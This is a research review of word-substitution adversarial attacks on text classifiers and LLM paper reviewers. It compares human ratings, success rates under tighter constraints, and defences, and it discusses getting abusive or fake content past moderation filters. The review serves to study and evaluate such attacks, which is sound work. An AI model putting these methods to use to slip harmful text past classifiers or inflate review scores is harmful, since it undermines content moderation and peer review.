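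These estimates assume that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that the true figures are probably lower, partly because readers are harder to satisfy when a text contains several changes. But valid replacements may cluster in certain texts, which would raise the figures. If q were 0.48 in half the texts and 0 in the rest, the average would still be 0.24, but the chance that two replacements are both valid would double from 5.8% to 11.5%. The definition is also strict, since a review can make the same complaint even if the meaning of one word changes slightly.

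Later studies still show raters the original text. For *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, four native speakers, two of them with degrees in Arabic, rated 150 altered hotel reviews. The paper divides their average grammar score for altered texts by their average for the originals, to allow for raters who mark everything harshly. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), two linguists see the original with two altered versions and choose which better keeps its meaning and which sounds more natural. The paper uses human raters because automatic scores had agreed poorly with human judgement in InCrediblAE, an earlier evaluation of altered texts.

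### People as attackers

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can find good word substitutions. If people also fail, the fault may lie in the task and not in the algorithms. The study asked 43 crowd workers to mislead a RoBERTa classifier by changing single words in 170 IMDB reviews while preserving the meaning and grammar. A web page highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and updated the classifier's prediction after every attempt.

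The researchers ran four attacks from TextAttack on the same reviews. SememePSO is the HowNet attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues call PSO, and Genetic is FGA. A separate group of people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of every version from 1 to 5. The figures in the table cover only texts that misled the classifier, except for the success rate and the last column. The query averages also exclude texts that changed sentiment.

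| Attacker | Success rate | Sentiment preserved | Average loss of naturalness | Average queries | Texts with more errors than the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 11 | 34.7% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 515 | 56.5% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 293 | 92.4% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | about 141,000 | 22.4% |

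The workers misled the classifier about half the time, but raters thought that 42% of those reviews no longer expressed the original sentiment. Without the instructions to preserve meaning and grammar, the workers had succeeded on 86% of reviews. Many workers probably met the stricter demands only in part. Mozes and colleagues also gave the task to researchers with experience in language processing, who succeeded less often than the crowd workers.

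The differences between attackers were less clear for naturalness. TextFooler's successful texts lost significantly more naturalness than those of Genetic and SememePSO, but no other difference between successful attacks was significant. The workers' texts were therefore about as natural as the algorithms', and the workers needed far fewer queries. The workers could not try thousands of versions of a review, so their success rates are not directly comparable with the algorithms'.

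The reviews were long enough that a substitution could reverse the meaning of one sentence without changing how raters judged the whole review. One reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which turned the sentence into praise, while SememePSO changed it to "deepest" and a human worker to "simplest". Raters still gave all three versions a sentiment score between 1.0 and 1.4, close to the most negative possible, presumably because the rest of the review also criticised the film.

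Two other studies compare people with algorithms. In one, a pilot, You and Lowd let people choose among an attack's candidate words or type their own. For example, PWWS changed the beer brand "Pabst Blue Ribbon" to "Pabst disconsolate Ribbon". A person who saw which words the attack had targeted wrote "Pabst cheap beer" instead, which also misled the classifier. Texts that people had helped to write scored higher for grammar and plausibility, but You and Lowd made and rated all 532 texts themselves.

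*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) examines rewrites of whole statements. Its 349 raters judged whether each statement followed realistically from a summary of the original. They gave human rewrites significantly lower scores than rewrites by a language model, and the researchers excluded 70 of the 293 human rewrites as a result. In both studies with independent raters, people trying to mislead a classifier strayed further from the original than the algorithms did.

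### The claim that 90% of altered texts are bad

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents a collection of altered texts for testing language models. According to its abstract, around 90% of the texts attacks produced either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators. You and Lowd repeat this claim, but it is stronger than the procedure behind the figure supports.

Before any person read the texts, a program removed 60–80% of them. It discarded texts that misled one classifier but not two others, and those in which the attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Failing either test does not show that readers would misunderstand a text. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining text, and the researchers kept it only if at least four chose the original label. They removed 30–40% of these texts because too few workers agreed, and another 20–30% because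 the majority chose a different label.

At the middle of each range, the program would remove 70 of every 100 texts, and the workers would reject about 18 of the remaining 30, leaving 12. This matches the overall loss of about 90%, but the workers rejected only about 60% of the texts they read.

Even that figure includes some texts with nothing wrong with them. Workers qualified by labelling at least 85% of a practice set correctly. If each worker were right 85% of the time and made errors independently, about 16% of unaltered texts would also fail to get four correct votes. The automatic filter, which required a text to mislead all three classifiers, may also have biased the sample towards texts whose meaning had changed, because all three should change their answer if an attack really turns a positive review into a negative one.

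The results give little reason to prefer either source of candidates. Averaged over the five tasks, the complete procedure removed 94.0% of TextFooler's successful texts, 93.9% of SememePSO's and 94.4% of BERT-Attack's. On SST-2, agreement among the workers (kappa) before filtering was 0.20 for TextFooler, 0.22 for SememePSO and 0.24 for BERT-Attack. It was 0.50 for TextBugger, which introduces typing errors, so the workers evidently found misspelled words easier to interpret than substituted ones.

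### Why the results for BAE conflict

The BAE paper reported that annotators recognised the sentiment of BAE's texts slightly more often than that of TextFooler's. The independent studies found the opposite, by a wide margin in one case.

| Study | Version of BAE | Target model | Texts | Correct label, BAE | Correct label, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and Ramakrishnan, Amazon | authors' own | BERT | 10 words on average | 85.2% | 79.1% |
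| Garg and Ramakrishnan, MR | authors' own | BERT | 20 words on average | 84.6% | 82.0% |
| Mozes and colleagues | TextAttack | RoBERTa | full IMDB reviews | 82% | 93% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | TextAttack | DistilBERT | at most 50 words | 55.4% | 85.9% |

BAE's deficit in the survey of 378 people is too large to be explained by chance. TextFooler led by 31 points in the label results, which are based on 233 ratings for BAE and 192 for TextFooler. The margin of error is 8 points if these ratings are treated as independent. In BAE's own study, BAE led by an average of 3.3 points, also with a margin of about 8, so the two ranges are far apart. TextFooler's 11-point lead in Mozes and colleagues' study is less certain because its margin is about 10.

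The choice of texts explains only part of the conflict. Long reviews probably helped both attacks in Mozes and colleagues' study, but the texts in the other two studies were short. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' sample, texts with more than 20% of their words changed accounted for 78% of the ratings for TextFooler and 67% of those for BAE, so the many heavily altered texts are unlikely to have put BAE at a disadvantage. Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators may have remembered the originals, but that would have raised the scores of both attacks, and it is hard to see why it would have raised BAE's by 30 points more.

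The difference in target model is also unlikely to be the cause. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, which Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked. Hauser and colleagues also attacked BERT, using the library's version of BAE, and BAE still received the lowest ratings for meaning. None of these studies varied the target model while keeping the attacks and raters the same, so the target model may still have a smaller effect.

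The most likely cause is a missing antonym filter, which Garg and Ramakrishnan used in sentiment tasks. Dyrmishi and colleagues write that they used the original authors' default parameters, but TextAttack's version of BAE omits this filter and checks replacements only for part of speech and sentence similarity.

The sentence similarity check offers little protection, especially in short texts. The library skips it for texts shorter than 15 words. Garg and Ramakrishnan told the library's developers that their own code set the minimum similarity score to 0.1 for such texts, which is low enough to accept almost any substitution. Their Amazon reviews averaged ten words, so the antonym filter must have been the main safeguard for those reviews.

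The library's limit also seems looser than the original for longer texts, apparently by mistake. BAE's code was based on TextFooler's, which measured similarity as 1 minus the angle between the two sentence vectors, in radians. A minimum similarity of 0.8 therefore allows angles up to 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. The library's developers converted this minimum to 1 − 0.2/π, or 0.936, which is correct for a scale that divides the angle by π. But the library uses 0.936 as a minimum cosine, which allows angles up to about 21 degrees.

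The library's version of BAE is stricter than the original code in one respect: it compares each new text with the complete original text, while the original code compared it with the text before the latest change. Chiang and Lee describe the library's version differently. The library's version of TextFooler still makes the weaker comparison and allows an angle of about 29 degrees between the two sentence encodings. Even so, TextFooler kept the label far more often than BAE, which suggests that its word vectors, rather than the sentence encoder, preserved the label.

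The library's version of BAE may also differ from the original in how it handles word fragments. Garg and Ramakrishnan said that they kept only whole words, by looking up BERT's predictions in GloVe's vocabulary, but this step does not appear in the library's settings for BAE. In the review quoted above, BAE changed "dullest" to "liest", which looks like the end of a word such as "ugliest". Fragments would also help to explain why LanguageTool found extra errors in 92.4% of BAE's texts, and why BAE's median replacement in Hauser and colleagues' AG News experiment occurred only four times in the training data, compared with 344 times for BERT-Attack. But fragments probably did not cause the low label accuracy in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, whose participants noticed added errors in only 29% of BAE's texts.

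Two other results support the explanation based on antonyms. CLARE, which has no antonym filter either, had the same label accuracy as BAE in the survey. And when LLM-Attack's constraints made both BAE and TextFooler choose words close to the original in a table of word vectors, evaluators labelled their texts about equally well. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by running BAE with and without an antonym filter on the same short reviews and asking the same people to label the results.

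## What the attacks achieve when quality is enforced

An attack's success rate depends on how poor a replacement its constraints accept. To measure the size of this effect, Morris and colleagues had people rate the output of two attacks that use counter-fitted vectors. They then tightened the constraints of one attack until raters accepted its results, and reran it against classifiers for the same datasets.

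The two attacks were TextFooler, aimed at BERT, and the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues, aimed at an LSTM. In the survey on meaning described earlier, TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 out of 5 and the genetic algorithm's averaged 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4. Morris and colleagues suspect TextFooler scored higher because of its sentence-encoder check, though the target models also differed.

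According to the grammar checker LanguageTool, 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of the genetic algorithm's contained more errors than the original texts. People rarely make some of these errors. In 3,115 altered texts, LanguageTool found a plural after "a" or "an" 294 times, as in "a grates, lanky flick", compared with 20 times in the originals. On MR film reviews, workers judged 57% of TextFooler's sentences to be computer-altered, compared with 19% of the unaltered ones.

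### Tightening TextFooler

To choose a stricter word-vector threshold, Morris and colleagues showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9, which allows an angle of about 26 degrees between the vectors instead of TextFooler's 60. With that limit, they generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, and chose 0.98 because workers agreed on average that the texts generated at that threshold kept their meaning. They measured sentence similarity with a BERT encoder trained for that task, although Chiang and Lee list USE. Morris and colleagues also rejected any change that added an error flagged by LanguageTool. The resulting attack is TextFooler-Adj, whose replacements Chiang and Lee later analysed.

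| Dataset | Meaning score, TextFooler | Meaning score, TextFooler-Adj | Success, TextFooler | Success, TextFooler-Adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The meaning scores are higher partly because Morris and colleagues picked thresholds at which workers approved of the output. By design, the new texts also add no errors that LanguageTool detects, but it misses many wrong verb forms. Workers still correctly distinguished altered MR sentences from real ones 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

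In ten randomly chosen attacks on MR, the stricter constraints of TextFooler-Adj turned eight of TextFooler's successes into failures. Only one sentence misled the classifier under both attacks. TextFooler changed its phrase "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", and TextFooler-Adj changed it to "clever traits".

The low success rates do not measure how often an acceptable substitution exists, because a threshold of 0.9 also excludes many good synonyms and TextFooler-Adj can only use words from the counter-fitted table. But many of its replacements are other forms of the same word, which can break the grammar. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" made BERT classify the comment as positive. The new wording is slightly odd, but no reader would take it as praise, so the classifier made a real mistake.

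### The effect of each constraint

Morris and colleagues then removed one constraint at a time from TextFooler-Adj. The table gives the resulting success rates.

| Constraint removed | Yelp | IMDB | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| Grammar check | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% |
| Sentence similarity | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% |
| Word-vector similarity | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% |

The word-vector limit restrained the attack most, and the two entailment datasets showed the same pattern. Without this limit, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, even though every altered text had to reach a sentence similarity of 0.98. The original TextFooler, with looser settings throughout, succeeded on 85.0%. A very strict similarity threshold therefore does little by itself to restrain the attack. This matters for contextual substitution, because TextAttack's versions of BAE and CLARE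 rely on a sentence encoder to preserve meaning and have no word-vector limit.

The grammar check changed the success rate by about one percentage point. Either the similarity limits had already removed most of the ungrammatical candidates, or LanguageTool failed to detect those that remained. Morris and colleagues report only success rates for these versions, so the experiment does not show how much meaning each constraint preserved.

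### Search methods under equal constraints

Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic algorithm. The difference could come from a better search method or from looser constraints, since TextFooler accepted words with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic algorithm required at least 0.75. To separate the two explanations, Morris and colleagues used their library, TextAttack, which divides an attack into a goal, constraints, a transformation and a search method, so a researcher can change one and keep the others. They ran both search methods under both sets of constraints on 1,000 MR sentences.

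| Constraints | Search | Success | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler | genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TextFooler-Adj | greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TextFooler-Adj | genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search did slightly better under both sets of constraints, reversing the published ranking, but it needed at least 40 times as many queries. Its 1.4-point lead under the strict constraints could be due to chance. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by more than 80 points, compared with at most four for changing the search method. (The paper reports TextFooler's success rate on MR as 86.6% in one experiment and 91.1% in the other, a gap as large as the effect of the search method.) A new attack's higher success rate may therefore come entirely from looser constraints.

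Hauser and colleagues found that changing one detail of a constraint can have a similar effect. They made TextFooler's sentence check compare each new version of a text with the original instead of the previous version. With the thresholds unchanged, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. The published check had hardly restrained the attack, since removing it altogether raised the rates only to 88.8% and 91.4%.

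### Candidate sources under equal constraints

Comparing dictionaries with language models by success rate can mislead in the same way. Hauser and colleagues provide some evidence on this by adding TextFooler's word-vector limit of 0.5 to three other attacks.

| Attack | AG News, original | AG News, with limit | Yelp, original | Yelp, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 85.0% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
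| PWWS | 65.0% | 16.4% | 92.2% | 33.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 20.7% | 93.5% | 49.5% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 0.3% | 31.5% | 0.4% |

BERT-Attack had the highest success rate on Yelp before quality was enforced, but about half of its successes depended on words whose counter-fitted vectors are far from the original word's. BAE almost stopped working because few of BERT's 50 predictions were close enough to the original word and also kept the sentence similarity above BAE's high minimum.

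TextFooler lost nothing because it already had this limit and takes its candidates from the same vectors the limit uses. The fairer comparison is between PWWS and BERT-Attack, since neither uses those vectors or has a strong sentence check. BERT-Attack did better on both datasets, but the two attacks also search differently, and nobody rated the texts they produced under the new limit.

Two experiments described earlier gave opposite results. Under LLM-Attack's constraints, which include a word-vector limit, TextFooler succeeded more often than BAE, though its texts aroused more suspicion. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, which had no such limit, candidates from a masked model succeeded more often than those from WordNet or the nearest neighbours.

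The disagreement about success probably reflects the constraints. A word-vector limit favours candidates from a word-vector table, and a perplexity limit would favour candidates from a language model, so a comparison can still be biased when every attack has the same automatic constraints. A better test would compare two attacks that differ only in their candidates, as A2T and A2T-MLM do, and count the altered texts that both mislead the classifier and satisfy the same human raters.

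### The claim that BERT is robust

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests. They base this partly on their estimate, described earlier, that very few successful attacks preserve the meaning. They also argue that defences that take little compute stop most of the attacks, and that success rates fall steeply under reasonable thresholds.

Their defence has two steps. During training, they find the words that matter most to the classifier's prediction, replace them with neighbours from the counter-fitted table, and add the altered texts to the training data. A word w becomes the neighbour v with a probability proportional to

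1 − cos(w, v)

A neighbour with a similarity of 0.5 is five times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.9. Attacks also tend to choose more distant neighbours, so the training data resembles their output without anyone having to run an attack.

The second step takes place when the classifier receives a text. A program makes eight versions of it, each with 40% of the words (excluding stop words) replaced at random by neighbours, and adds up the classifier's raw scores for each class:

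predicted class = argmaxⱼ Σᵢ lⱼ(xᵢ), for i = 1 to 8

where lⱼ(xᵢ) is the score of class j for version xᵢ. An attack usually depends on a few particular words, and replacing some of them often restores the correct answer.

On AG News, the training step reduced TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4%, and both steps together reduced it to 3.9%. On Yelp, the rate fell from 90.5% to 29.8% and then to 4.4%. The success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack, with the word-vector limit added, also fell below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered texts dropped by less than one point.

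These figures probably overstate the protection, because the attacks searched for texts that would mislead the classifier without its second step. An attacker who could query the complete system would search for texts that still mislead it after the random replacements. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this and did not test such attacks, but they expect them to remain difficult.

Results are also mixed on whether training on altered texts helps. Morris and colleagues trained BERT on MR with 7,382 examples from TextFooler or 825 from TextFooler-Adj. TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews and TextFooler-Adj's raised it slightly, but neither set made the classifier significantly harder to attack. Hauser and colleagues found that adding TextFooler's output to the training data lowered TextFooler's success rate to 56.2% on AG News but raised it to 95.1% on Yelp.

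The defence is weak support for the claim that BERT is robust, because a classifier that needs special training to withstand these replacements was vulnerable without it. The estimate of invalid attacks is better evidence, but it covers only the substitutions the attacks found. TextFooler stops once it has misled the classifier, even if the new words are poor, so it may miss an acceptable substitution that would also have worked. Hauser and colleagues' strictest version of TextFooler, with minimum similarities of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, still succeeded on 7.5% of AG News items and 11.1% of Yelp reviews.

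The conclusion also depends on what counts as a valid attack. Hauser and colleagues require every replacement to preserve the meaning, but participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey labelled reviews altered by TextFooler almost as accurately as the originals. If an attack only has to preserve the label, most of TextFooler's successes against sentiment classifiers expose real mistakes. BERT looks fairly robust to careful synonym swaps, but much less so to clumsy text whose sentiment people can still recognise.

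### Whether readers must fail to notice

Researchers also disagree about whether an altered text has to pass as ordinary writing. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argued that a practical attack must be unnoticeable and grammatical, and that visible errors are acceptable only in examples meant to strengthen a model. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also says the changes must be imperceptible, and explains that researchers use automatic measures because human checks are slow and expensive.

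Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that quality matters because an altered text must still have its intended effect on readers after it passes the filter. They cite a fake news story altered to mention a "Donald Hobo", a name that reveals the manipulation. Clarity matters for the same reason, as participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they found unclear but only 25.5% of those they found very clear.

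Far fewer altered texts pass when they must seem natural as well as be labelled correctly. If participants' judgements of naturalness and label were independent, only about 29% of the altered texts in the survey would meet both requirements. The true share is probably higher, because a clear text is easier to label and arouses less suspicion.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that security research should rank misleading the classifier, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries above fluency and small changes. Someone posting an abusive message needs to get it past the filter and have its target understand it. The abuse still works if the target notices strange spelling or wording. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) had already called attacks that need dictionaries or word vectors implausible for spam and social media,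 since ordinary users lack the necessary access to the classifier.

Chen and colleagues tested several attacks on BERT classifiers for security tasks, giving the attacks access only to the predicted class. They also tested ROCKET, their own simple method, which mainly alters the spelling of words. Human annotators rated how well the altered texts preserved the harmful meaning, on a scale from 0 to 2. The table shows the results for disinformation, which here means fake or unverified product reviews, and for toxic comments. It gives success rates for two datasets per task. SememePSO is the HowNet attack.

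| Attack | Success, disinformation | Success, toxic comments | Meaning, disinformation | Meaning, toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 9.0%, 18.2% | 10.4%, 12.5% | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 18.8%, 69.0% | 9.9%, 20.2% | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| SememePSO | 23.8%, 67.2% | 66.9%, 51.9% | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 43.0%, 94.6% | 56.8%, 40.4% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| ROCKET | 38.7%, 97.2% | 72.4%, 64.2% | 1.78 | 1.98 |

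BERT-Attack was among the most successful word-substitution attacks, but it preserved the harmful meaning least. Even by Chen and colleagues' standard, an attack fails if the abusive message no longer reads as abusive. The likely cause is that BERT-Attack doesn't test whether a predicted word is close in meaning to the original. Chen and colleagues suspect very uncommon replacement words instead, but Hauser and colleagues' counts suggest otherwise, at least for news. BERT-Attack's median replacement was far more common in the AG News training data than TextFooler's (18 appearances) or PWWS's (24).

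On two spam email datasets, none of the word-substitution attacks succeeded on more than 2.2% of the texts. Chen and colleagues attribute results like this to the attacker's restricted access and to features of the tasks on which classifiers are already very accurate. Success rates from experiments that let the attacker read the classifier's probabilities may therefore overstate the threat to a real filter.

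The two positions overlap. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, and object only to putting fluency ahead of the attacker's main goals. They also consider small changes important when researchers use altered texts as training data. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on who is attacking what, and that human perception doesn't matter if a system neither involves nor affects people. Both require the altered text to keep the message or class that motivated the attack.

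Evaluation practice has only partly changed. *Q-FAKER* (2025) tests its attack on four of Chen and colleagues' security tasks but still measures text quality by USE similarity, perplexity and added grammatical errors.

### Large language models as targets

Most of these experiments attacked BERT or similar classifiers. Lin and colleagues' experiment on automated paper reviewing tested four larger models released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-3.1. They counted an attack as successful if it raised a paper's total score by at least one point.

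On papers submitted to a machine-learning conference between 2020 and 2023, TextFooler succeeded in 85% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, and BERT-Attack in 71% to 90%. TextFooler had the higher rate on all four models, but by only one to three points on every model except Llama. These rates are not comparable with those for BERT classifiers, because a small rise in a score is a much weaker effect than a change of class.

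Lin and colleagues also tested whether 31 graduate students noticed the changes. Participants saw an altered paper beside an unaltered one and were asked which was which. The reported accuracy was 63% for TextFooler and 50% for BERT-Attack, but this evidently excludes people who said they could not tell. The percentages are consistent with 29 participants per attack, of whom 16 gave a definite answer for TextFooler and eight for BERT-Attack. When participants knew that a paper had been altered and looked for the affected paragraph, they found it 26% of the time for TextFooler and 8% for BERT-Attack.

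BERT-Attack's changes were therefore hard to spot in a long paper, as expected of words chosen to fit their sentences. But the participants did not judge whether the changes preserved the meaning. A reader could easily overlook the earlier change from "implicit" to "explicit", even though it reverses the meaning. Sharma and colleagues' 2026 study of attacks on question answering came closer to having people check meaning, but its annotators judged only a sample of the altered questions.
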